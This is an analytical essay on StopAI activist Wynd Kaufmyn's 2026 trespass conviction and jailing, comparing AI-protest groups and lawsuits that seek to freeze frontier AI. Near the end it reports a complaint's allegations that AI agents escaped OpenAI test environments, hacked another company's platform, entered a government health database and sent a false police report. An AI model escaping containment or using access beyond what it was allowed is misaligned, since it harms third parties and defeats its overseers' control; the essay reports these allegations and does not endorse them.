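Musk cofounded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it. He accused Altman and other leaders of looting it by turning it into a business, which NTD reports was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial. Russell was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology. On 30 April, before Russell took the stand, Judge Gonzalez Rogers barred extinction scenarios from his testimony.

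This limit was sensible in that case. Whether Altman broke a promise to a charity does not depend on whether AI will kill everyone, and expert testimony about human extinction might have distracted jurors from the company's corporate structure. The Jamaica Gleaner reported that AI's dangers still came up, despite a warning from the judge.

The risk of extinction mattered much more to Kaufmyn's trespassing case than to the civil suit over control of OpenAI, because it was her whole reason for being at the company's door. Her jury therefore had more reason to hear about the danger of OpenAI's technology. Begert did not have to follow Gonzalez Rogers, who was applying federal rules of evidence in the civil suit. It is unclear whether he set his own limits on what Russell could say.

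OpenAI was a party in the Oakland trial, so its lawyers could object to Russell's testimony and question him. In the San Francisco trial, only Foley could challenge Russell, and Foley had little need to.

In both cases, Russell's warnings did not answer the question the jury had to decide. eWEEK's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) called his testimony in the Oakland trial the clearest technical warning Musk's lawyers had yet produced, but said it did not answer the central legal question.

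Musk's case ended on the question of whether he had sued in time, which was even further from AI. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had not, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims. Even with almost unlimited money for lawyers, Musk had failed to get a jury's judgment on how OpenAI behaved. Kaufmyn, whose trial opened two weeks later, hoped to use a trespass case to get a jury's judgment on a much bigger question.

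### The Golden Gate Bridge trial

In July 2026, a month after Kaufmyn's conviction, another San Francisco jury convicted seven people of misdemeanors for blocking the Golden Gate Bridge in April 2024, but could not agree on the most serious charge, felony conspiracy. Their protest, against the war in Gaza, had stopped traffic for hours.

Their lawyers had built the defense on intent. This has an advantage over necessity because intent is part of the crime, so the defense only has to raise a reasonable doubt about it. Conspiracy charges suit this defense because they require both an agreement to commit a crime and an intent to carry it out.

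Because a deadlock is not an acquittal, prosecutors can usually try the charge again. A deadlock also doesn't show how many jurors were on each side or why. Some may have doubted the protesters' intent, while others may have thought conspiracy was too serious a charge for blocking traffic. But both juries held protesters responsible for blocking something, and the only charge on which either jury deadlocked depended heavily on intent.

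StopAI was fortunate not to face the same charge. California lets prosecutors charge a conspiracy to commit a misdemeanor as a felony, and StopAI had announced its sit-down in advance and brought a chain, so Kaufmyn's prosecutors could have considered it. They may have thought that a few people outside a closed office did not deserve a felony case. That seems right, since the bridge protest trapped drivers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

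An intent defense could still have helped Kaufmyn on the trespass charge, especially after *Hsiung*, but it is unclear how far Mishaan tried one. The group had told a crowd it was going to lock the doors of "this company" and stop it building AGI, which would have made the defense awkward. An intent defense would also have undercut the claim that the blockade was necessary to save lives.

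## Sentence, jail and public reaction

Judge Michael Begert sentenced Wynd Kaufmyn to 14 days in county jail. On 22 June 2026, the day the court had set for sentencing, StopAI announced the sentence to about 20 supporters in front of San Francisco City Hall. Gazetteer SF reports that Kaufmyn also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay "fines and fees", which she could settle with 128 hours of community service.

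She had faced up to a year in jail, and had guessed when the trial opened that she wouldn't get the maximum. Nobody has reported the size of the fines, but working them off would take 128 hours, or sixteen eight-hour days, which is more than twice as long as the jail term.

### Why 14 days meant seven

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told reporters that her client would spend only seven days in jail because each day there earns two days of credit. She meant two days in total, the day itself and one extra. (With two extra days, Kaufmyn would have been out in less than five.)

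Under section 4019 of California's Penal Code, people in county jails earn credits for following the rules and doing the work they are given. For someone who earns all the credits, every two days in custody count as four days of the sentence. The credits come in two-day blocks, so the actual reduction can differ by a day.

Choiaqo described the sentence as "14 days minus time served", which would normally mean Kaufmyn had already spent a week in jail. But police had only cited her in February 2025, and the San Francisco District Attorney said after the verdict that she was out of custody.

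The best comparison for the length of the sentence is the Golden Gate Bridge case, which District Attorney Brooke Jenkins also prosecuted. *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Jenkins charged 26 people and that most were offered diversion, consisting of fines and community service. The seven who went to trial each received 30 days and a $1,000 fine that August. Their convictions included four counts of false imprisonment for trapping commuters on the bridge.

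By comparison, 14 days for sitting outside a closed office looks severe. As far as anyone has reported, nobody was stuck inside OpenAI's office. Begert's reasons for choosing jail are not public. It is also not publicly known whether prosecutors offered Kaufmyn diversion, though she would have had a reason to refuse it, since StopAI wanted a trial.

### The 20-yard order

Twenty yards very probably covers the sidewalk where officers had told Kaufmyn she could legally continue her protest, which is a better basis for a free speech complaint than anything about the jail term.

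The restriction is also fairly small. Someone standing 20 yards from a door can still hold up a sign that people going in can read. The zone is wider than the 36 feet the US Supreme Court allowed in the Florida clinic case, but judges generally have more freedom to restrict someone a jury has convicted.

The order was probably a condition of probation, though no report confirms this. If so, it would be hard to overturn completely. Under a 1975 ruling by California's supreme court, a judge should strike down a probation condition only if it is unrelated to the crime, forbids something otherwise legal, and does nothing to prevent future crimes. Keeping someone away from a door she blocked is plainly related to the crime. Mishaan could more usefully have argued that the order restricted more speech than necessary, and asked Begert to let Kaufmyn use the sidewalk as long as she didn't block anyone.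 Misdemeanor probation in California usually lasts no more than a year, so the order may expire around June 2027.

Mishaan said in June that the defense would challenge the order at the next court date. It is unclear whether she did or what Begert decided. The August accounts by Democracy Now!, Khan and Choiaqo mention neither the challenge nor an appeal against the convictions.

Misdemeanor appeals must be filed within 30 days of judgment, so the deadline would have passed in late July. Kaufmyn went to jail on schedule, which suggests that she didn't appeal, since California generally lets people who are appealing a misdemeanor jail sentence stay out on bail. But this is weak evidence, because she had said for months that she was willing to go to jail and may not have wanted to delay it.

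### Into jail on 14 August

Kaufmyn turned 69 on Thursday 13 August, the day before she had to surrender at the Hall of Justice at 850 Bryant Street. In *At 69, she’s the first person jailed for protesting AI*, an article for The San Francisco Standard, Shugerman (2026) describes her altering an old pair of jeans while she talked to reporters. She also bought coffee and doughnuts for a send-off at the courthouse, and had dinner planned with friends at one of her favorite restaurants in Oakland.

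Before going in, she said she was ready to face jail to "sound the alarm", according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). The headline quotes her appeal to the heads of the AI companies. Choiaqo quotes her as calling it "unconscionable and reprehensible" that they knew the dangers and carried on, and as saying she was "not the one that should be in jail".

On Wednesday 19 August she spoke to Democracy Now! by phone from San Francisco County Jail. In the part the program broadcast, she did not describe her cell, the other prisoners or how the staff treated her. She had promised in June to keep organizing while in jail, and the call is the only known example of her doing so.

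She spoke mostly about harm that AI is doing now, including surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and mass shootings. She also said AI had "fueled the genocide in Gaza", giving the example of "Where's Daddy?", an Israeli system that tracked people to their homes. Journalists have described that system as an Israeli military program, not an OpenAI product, so it gives little reason to blockade OpenAI, though it is a reason to worry about AI in war.

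Kaufmyn mentioned extinction in only one sentence, saying that AI systems would eventually take control and "ultimately, may kill all of us". She gave no date, though nine months earlier she had spoken of one to three years. The newer claim is much easier to defend, and it fits the group's decision to sound less frightening.

Her explanation of the executives' motives was weaker. She said they cared only about being "uploaded and made immortal". Sam Altman did tell MIT Technology Review in 2018 that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud, but that doesn't show that he cares about nothing else or that the other executives plan to do the same.

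With full credits, Kaufmyn would have been free by about 21 August.

### Was she the first?

The headline on Shugerman's article called Kaufmyn the first person jailed for protesting AI. Democracy Now! and IBTimes UK added "believed to be", and ynet put "first in the world" in quotation marks. Choiaqo instead called Kaufmyn's conviction the first for anti-AI activity.

Taken literally, the headline is wrong, because Guido Reichstadter spent at least a night in the same county's jail in December 2025, after police arrested him for returning to OpenAI. His alleged offense was disobeying a judge, but that doesn't make the headline right, because protesting AI is not itself a crime in San Francisco and Kaufmyn's offenses were trespass, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

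Others might also count as having been jailed for protesting AI, depending on how broadly "jailed" and "protesting AI" are defined. In April 2024, police arrested nine Google employees who had occupied company offices over a contract to supply Israel's government with cloud computing and AI. On 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn surrendered, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

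Unlike all of them, Kaufmyn served a sentence after a conviction. Calling Kaufmyn "the first person known to have served a jail sentence for protesting the development of AI" is probably accurate, though nobody has checked every court. Choiaqo's claim about convictions is more likely to be wrong, because someone who pleads guilty to trespass and pays a fine may never make the news.

### From one reporter to the international press

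On 1 June, Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to answer StopAI's invitation to the press conference before the trial. Local News Matters covered the verdict, and Gazetteer SF returned for the sentencing on 22 June. The crowd was about the same size as on 1 June, so the trial does not seem to have led many new supporters to turn up.

Coverage grew quickly once Kaufmyn went to jail. Shugerman's article appeared on 14 August, and Khan cites a Guardian report from 16 August. By 18 August, IBTimes UK, ynet in Israel and the Middle Eastern news site Al Bawaba, where Choiaqo writes, had also covered the story.

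There was somewhat less reporting than the number of outlets suggests. Choiaqo took a long quotation from Kaufmyn from a post on X, and ynet relied on other reports. Gazetteer SF had published nearly all the legal facts in June, including the date she would go to jail. The August coverage added that Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, reported to jail the day after her birthday, and it put "first" in the headline.

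August was also a busy month for news about AI. Khan mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders had just urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, and that more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers had called for international coordination to slow it. Editors may have wanted a good story about people resisting AI, such as Kaufmyn's, but we can't know how much attention she would have received at a quieter time.

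Still, her jailing received far more coverage than her trial, which fits poorly with a strategy centered on persuading a jury. Most readers abroad learned of the case only because the jury had convicted her.

Democracy Now! ran Kaufmyn's call as a short introduction, then gave most of the segment, and its headline, to Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers. This was a good result for anyone who wants the public to hear about extinction, since Leahy explained superintelligence at length to an audience that might not otherwise have heard about it, but the segment did less to explain why anyone should chain a door in protest.

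### Rosa Parks, human rights and public safety

Some supporters have called Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk", according to Khan. Unlike Kaufmyn, Parks broke the rule she was protesting against when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955. Her arrest also set off a boycott in which most of the city's Black residents stayed off the buses for more than a year, while Kaufmyn's campaign has about 20 people.

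The comparison does fit in one way her supporters probably didn't intend, because Parks was not the first either. Nine months earlier, Montgomery police had arrested 15-year-old Claudette Colvin for the same refusal. Organizers chose to rally around Parks, partly because they thought the public would find her more sympathetic. Similarly, a 69-year-old retired teacher is a better symbol for StopAI than Reichstadter, given his old posts.

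The Human Rights Research Center, which published Khan's article, condemned the jailing and urged the authorities not to punish activists disproportionately. The center accurately describes Kaufmyn as having taken part in a nonviolent protest. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that disrupting daily activities doesn't by itself make an assembly violent. But the center's description omits that police had offered her a place to continue the protest legally. The committee also accepts that people may face proportionate penalties for what they do at a protest.

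The center's argument about proportion is stronger. A fine or community service alone would have punished the trespass, and a week in jail seems to have added little, since it was unlikely to deter a woman who said she was willing to go. Oddly, the center doesn't mention the 20-yard order in its statement, though the order restricts lawful speech and will last much longer than the jail term.

Jenkins took the opposite view. When she announced the verdict in June, she thanked the police for trying "to fairly accommodate the protest" and argued that public safety makes every other right possible. Her thanks were fair, since the police had offered the protesters the sidewalk. Her argument about safety suits the bridge case much better than this one, because there is no evidence that anybody was in danger outside OpenAI that Saturday.

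Indifference was a bigger problem for StopAI than hostility. Gazetteer SF wrote in June that the group had struggled to attract support in San Francisco even as public anger grew over data centers and the risks of AI.

### The turn to City Hall

At the June press conference, Kaufmyn said StopAI was shifting its attention from AI executives to the legislators in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She said the group had begun demonstrating there before the judge barred her from OpenAI's offices, which is consistent with the candlelit vigil StopAI held at City Hall the previous December.

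She wanted to win over all eleven members of the Board of Supervisors, the legislature of the city and county, starting with its president, Rafael Mandelman. They had met years earlier, when she was a professor and labor organizer at City College and he sat on the college's board. He came to what she called her "very special" divorce party. "I have such a warm place in my heart for him," she said.

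Knowing the board's president is an advantage for a group of 20, but the supervisors can't do what StopAI wants. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers, overrides any city or county law adopted since the start of that year that specifically regulates how those developers manage catastrophic risk. A San Francisco ban on building AGI would almost certainly be invalid, so Kaufmyn's demand is better directed at the state legislature or Congress.

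The supervisors could still pass a resolution asking the state or Congress to act. They could also restrict how the city uses AI, as they did in 2019 by banning city departments from using facial recognition. A resolution would have no legal force, but StopAI could seek one without anyone going to jail and could show it to legislators in Sacramento. Kaufmyn has little time to use her connection to Mandelman, because term limits require him to leave the board in January 2027.

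There is no report of the supervisors voting on StopAI's demands or holding a hearing about them, or of Mandelman responding to her. The new approach could also count against any member who returns to blocking doors. California's courts have long told protesters to take their case to elected officials, and a prosecutor could now point out that StopAI has already done so.

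## How StopAI differs from other groups that want AI paused

When StopAI turned to legislators in 2026, it adopted a method PauseAI was already using. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, Goldman reports. PauseAI is now a network of local groups, and Holly Elmore's PauseAI US is a separate organization. StopAI and PauseAI both want companies to stop trying to build AGI now, but they disagree about whether anyone should ever be allowed to start again and whether members may break the law.

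### A pause that could last forever

PauseAI wants a global halt to the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to do it "safely and under democratic control". A company that proved its system safe would still have to show that the public had a say in what it did. If researchers never found a way to control such systems, the pause would never end.

The two demands would therefore have much the same effect for years on a company that wants to train a bigger model, but their effects on everyone else would differ immediately. StopAI's 2024 proposal would require destroying every model as capable as GPT-4 and ban all AI-generated text, while PauseAI doesn't object to its own volunteers using AI. PauseAI uses AI models to translate its website and help improve it technically, and says it wants to avoid "purity spirals" about being against AI. After Transformer implied in November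 2025 that the protest groups were all anti-AI, a PauseAI supporter objected that "we are anti-AGI, this is COMPLETELY different".

StopAI may have narrowed its demand since 2024, at least in how it advertises itself. In January 2026 its Bluesky profile called for a permanent global ban on superintelligence and did not mention AGI. But a profile has little room for detail, and the following month Morgan still described the goal as a ban on both AGI and superintelligence.

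A pause is easier to support than the permanent ban StopAI wants. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and hopes AI will cure cancer can support a pause, whereas a permanent ban appeals mainly to people who think no amount of research will make AGI safe. One commenter on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* warned that by claiming extinction was more than 99% likely, StopAI was forcing even its "natural supporters in PauseAI" to say they disagreed with it.

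A permanent ban does have a practical advantage over a pause with conditions. Under a conditional pause, companies could argue that they had met the conditions, and they have far more money and expertise to make that case than the volunteers have to contest it. A permanent ban has no conditions to meet, so companies couldn't use that argument even if they were right.

### What members may do

PauseAI's code of conduct requires protesters to obey all local, regional and national laws and to follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety. Anyone keeping to this code on 22 February 2025 would have accepted the officers' offer and moved to the sidewalk.

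The code also rules out some legal behavior. Protesters promise to avoid verbal aggression and offensive language, and to talk about solutions rather than doom. In February 2025, Transformer reports, a StopAI protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a "fucking murderer". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and funds much of the work on AI safety. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. PauseAI's rules would forbid the insult whether or not it broke any law.

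PauseAI's reason is mostly credibility. Since people often dismiss its concerns as crazy, the group tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy". Elmore told Goldman that the group also vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that nobody associates it with extreme views.

Both groups are committed to nonviolence, but StopAI allows open, peaceful law-breaking, which PauseAI forbids. In its proposal, StopAI promises that it will never turn violent and will condemn anyone who does. Morgan reports that the group's website calls nonviolent resistance "the only answer".

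### What they have said about each other

PauseAI told Transformer that StopAI exists because PauseAI's leaders would not let Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter take "illegal direct actions". This matches Elmore's blunter account of throwing them out. The groups had been close enough that Kirchner helped organize a PauseAI protest in 2024.

After OpenAI locked its offices in November 2025, PauseAI US said that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". This is consistent with the joint protest if the protest took place before the split. PauseAI US also needed to distance itself that week, since many people hearing about StopAI for the first time would not have known the difference between the two groups.

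StopAI aimed its best-known insults at others, including Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has campaigned against building superintelligence since before StopAI or PauseAI existed. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), StopAI organiser Remmelt Ellen complained that "too many people" were standing on the sidelines worrying that everyone could die soon. That criticism is fair to some AI researchers but not to PauseAI, which was already protesting.

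Relations between StopAI and people who want a pause have since become friendlier. In March 2026 StopAI joined a protest by Stop the AI Race, a group led by Michaël Trazzi, the filmmaker who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports that dozens of people walked between the three companies' offices. They asked the chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause, in which each company would stop if the others did too. StopAI could march for this without giving up its demand for a permanent ban, because a pause would be a step toward one.

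After the attack on Sam Altman's home that April, the two groups also defended themselves in nearly the same way. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that without organized, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore of StopAI likewise said that nonviolent organizing gives people something else to do.

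### Whether arrests help

Defenders of blockades say that lawful protest gets ignored and that going to jail shows the protesters mean it. "We are that serious," Ellen wrote of the founders' willingness to be arrested repeatedly. He contrasted this with opinion polls, which take little commitment to answer. In one from 2023, 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence, but Ellen thought most of them did not yet feel strongly about it. He hoped the blockades would show worried people that they could act too.

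StopAI's own experience partly supports this. Its lawful picket and its press conference before the trial drew little notice, but Wynd Kaufmyn's week in jail made news on several continents.

Some politicians do listen to lawful campaigners. ControlAI, which holds no demonstrations, persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction, according to Transformer. Elmore was on her way to meetings with members of Congress when she heard about the attack on Altman's home. Neither these campaigners nor StopAI has won a pause, so results so far give no basis for choosing between their tactics.

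Critics often say that law-breaking ties AI safety to extremism. This argument fits poorly with the response to the April 2026 attack, when commentators linked the suspect to PauseAI, the group with the strict rules. PauseAI says its moderators had once warned him about an ambiguous message on its public chat server. It called trying to use the attack against peaceful campaigners "as opportunistic as it is wrong".

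Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has criticized both groups for years, also seems to object to the message more than to the blockades. She told Goldman that Elmore was "never advocating violence" but was "raising the stakes about doom". If her objection is to warning that everyone may die, it also applies to groups that obey the law.

The case against violence is much stronger. The LessWrong post *You can't trust violence* argues that terrorism would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent, and turn AI into a national security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. Little of this applies to sitting in a doorway, but a blockade does give hostile commentators an arrest to point to, and it makes it a bit easier for inattentive readers to see a protester as a criminal, and then as an extremist.

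The risk to members is a more practical objection. Kaufmyn was retired and could spend a week in jail without losing a job. A nurse, a foreign student or a single parent would risk far more. StopAI also held legal protests, so people could take part without being arrested. But its plan depended on recruiting 3.5% of the population, and most of those people can't risk a criminal record. A group that promises no arrests can recruit them more easily.

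StopAI's historical evidence does not help much in choosing between the groups. Its proposal cites Erica Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones, but PauseAI is nonviolent too.

The proposal's other example is Just Stop Oil, the British climate group that blocked roads and entrances. StopAI says the group stopped new oil and gas licenses with the support of far less than 1% of the population. In 2023, Britain's Labour Party adopted a policy of issuing no new licenses, and it won the election in July 2024. But its leader, Keir Starmer, openly criticized Just Stop Oil's tactics. The protests may have kept the issue in the news, or Labour may have chosen the policy for other reasons.

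### Studies of disruptive protest

Experiments give some support to both sides. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six in which people learned about protests that varied in how extreme they were. Some of the extreme protests blocked a highway. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less. This was mainly because they found it harder to identify with the protesters.

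A disruptive group could still help more moderate groups in the same movement, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The moderate group's description stayed the same, but participants supported it more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderate one looked more reasonable by comparison.

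Radical tactics produced this effect, but radical aims did not. So if StopAI makes PauseAI look moderate, it probably does so mostly by blockading OpenAI, with its demand for a permanent ban adding little.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil activists climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for several days. YouGov surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and milder environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth.

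That is a small increase, and the survey had no comparison group unaffected by the protests. The annual UN climate summit also opened that week, which could have raised support for any environmental group. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

These findings don't apply well to StopAI. Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, which had stopped traffic on one of the country's busiest roads, but few Americans had any reason to notice StopAI chaining an office door on a Saturday. People who haven't heard of a protest can't dislike the protesters or compare them with a milder group.

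A contrast also works only if people can tell the two groups apart. The British public had known Friends of the Earth for fifty years, whereas PauseAI is three years old. Its first conference, in London in June 2025, drew about 60 volunteers, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Its name is easily confused with StopAI's, and Goldman's headline called both "anti-AI groups". The blockades have probably changed general public opinion very little. They may have had more effect on the few thousand people who follow AI safety closely, including staff at AI companies, but none of these studies measured opinion among such people.

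### Thirteen arrests in Washington

By the summer of 2026, StopAI was no longer the only group confronting OpenAI at its offices. On Monday 10 August, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, where OpenAI has a lobbying office. Wilkins reports that they unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs such as "OpenAI bought my Senator". After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry and took them to three police stations.

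The Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT organized the occupation. Sunrise is a youth climate group, best known for a 2018 sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's office that drew attention to the Green New Deal. QuitGPT urges people to stop using ChatGPT. The two groups described the occupation as one of many actions in more than 20 states that month, all calling on politicians to "Dump Big Tech".

The students used StopAI's tactic but had a different complaint. Raya Gupta, a student organizer, said her friends had chosen to risk arrest because their generation could not count on having jobs, clean drinking water or elections that technology companies hadn't bought. She did not mention extinction in the statement Wilkins quotes. People can share all these worries without believing that AGI is possible, so the students have many more potential supporters than StopAI does.

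They also chose a better target for their purpose, protesting against lobbying at a lobbying office on a Monday afternoon.

The students would have had trouble copying StopAI's plan for a trial. In Washington, a person charged with unlawful entry to private property generally has no right to a jury, because the maximum sentence is only 180 days. The police report did not name the 13, and the outcomes of their cases are not publicly known.

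### The October walkout

Lawful protest also grew. On 20 October 2026, activists in 50 US cities and on college campuses walked out to demand a freeze on AI development that would give the public and Congress time to set rules for the technology, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions had launched that August, organized the walkout. Its stated aims are to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to bring about federal legislation.

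About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI in San Francisco. Some signs were about data centers using up water, and others read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". One speaker, Max Blair, was from Stop the AI Race.

That is roughly the number of people StopAI brought to City Hall for Kaufmyn's trial. The new organization drew no more people in OpenAI's home city, even though it had unions behind it, asked for something milder and broke no laws. This suggests that StopAI's blockades are not the main reason its crowds are small. There may be few people in San Francisco who are willing to spend a weekday outside an AI company, perhaps because many residents' jobs depend on one.

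Irreplaceable's advantage was that it could organize in 49 other cities on the same day, which StopAI has never shown it can do. The permanent ban StopAI wants would need support in Congress, and two dozen people in each of 50 congressional districts would help more than 1,200 in one.

### David Krueger and Evitable

StopAI has had few allies who are respected in the AI field. The clearest is David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who works on AI safety. In late 2025 he launched Evitable, a nonprofit that, according to Transformer, aims to "inform and organize the public to confront societal-scale risks of AI".

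Krueger's only known support for the trial campaign was his speech at the press conference before Kaufmyn's hearing. There is no public evidence that Evitable paid for the defense or took part in a blockade. Sizemore, speaking for StopAI, called Evitable loosely affiliated with the group, Gazetteer SF reports.

Still, Krueger's appearance mattered for a group that readers had compared to cranks. Researchers who worry about AI have mostly tried to influence companies and governments from the inside, and many would be nervous about appearing alongside someone on trial for trespass. Krueger called for direct, nonviolent action, which can include breaking the law but doesn't have to, so his position is somewhere between PauseAI's and StopAI's.

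### Asking a judge for a freeze

On 12 November, three weeks after the walkout, four nonprofits filed their civil suit against OpenAI and four other AI companies. Nagle has the documents. The nonprofits are the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, which shares its name with the group behind the walkout. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

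The California nonprofits want a court order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the order would also bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. People could keep using existing chatbots, so the request is closer to PauseAI's demand than to StopAI's.

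The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are developing AGI or superintelligence at all and letting AI systems improve themselves. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that these practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

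Much of the evidence in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) will be familiar to readers of StopAI's leaflets. The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 line about the end of the world and, like StopAI, present it as a serious announcement. They also quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", a phrase that covers disasters well short of extinction.

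According to the plaintiffs, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that same week that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. This newer quotation is better evidence because companies can be liable for misleading statements in such filings, so they have reason to be careful. But they also have reason to list every conceivable risk, since an investor who was warned has weaker grounds to sue.

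The plaintiffs can also cite past incidents. The complaint alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also alleges that other agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia police. StopAI had no such incidents to cite when it chained the doors in February 2025. In 2024, one reader had advised the group to wait until AI caused some concrete harm, which the nonprofits did, intentionally or not.

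The nonprofits' civil suit is based on the danger of AI. To decide whether an interference is unreasonable, a California court weighs how serious the harm is against how useful the conduct is, so it could hardly rule without hearing about both. In Kaufmyn's trespass case, by contrast, evidence of AI's danger could come in mainly through the necessity defense, which a judge could exclude.

The companies would also be there to answer with experts of their own, so the judge would hear the best arguments on each side.

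Executives' warnings would also be easier to use as evidence, because OpenAI is the opposing party here and the hearsay rule is less of an obstacle. Altman's "lights out for all of us" remark might count as a statement by OpenAI because he was running the company when he made it. His 2015 remark is harder to attribute to the company, since OpenAI did not exist yet.

StopAI wanted a jury, but it will not get one in this suit. California's supreme court ruled in 2020 that nobody has a right to a jury in cases under the Unfair Competition Law.

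Private plaintiffs must also show that they themselves lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That may be enough, because in 2023 the same court accepted an association's claim that it had spent staff time countering an insurer's policy. But the companies can reply that some of these groups were set up to warn people about AI.

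The biggest difficulty is probably how much the plaintiffs are asking for. California judges may refuse to issue an order under this law if it would require them to run complicated economic policy, as freezing the AI industry surely would. The companies can also point to SB 53, in which the legislature chose to regulate the largest developers and let them keep working. And an order would bind only the companies in the suit, leaving their competitors in China free to continue.

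No court had ruled on any of this by mid-November. A judge who finds the freeze excessive could still order a narrower measure, such as better containment of AI agents during tests.

State governments are making similar requests, and they have more lawyers and less trouble establishing standing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and other users. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October. They want a conditional pause, in which OpenAI could not build self-improving models unless it could ensure that the models share human values.

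After Florida's September request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The July escape may have contributed more to the pause than the lawsuit did.

Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, describes a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The conditional pause that StopAI marched for in March would be open to the same accusation if the companies arranged it among themselves, but not if Congress imposed it.
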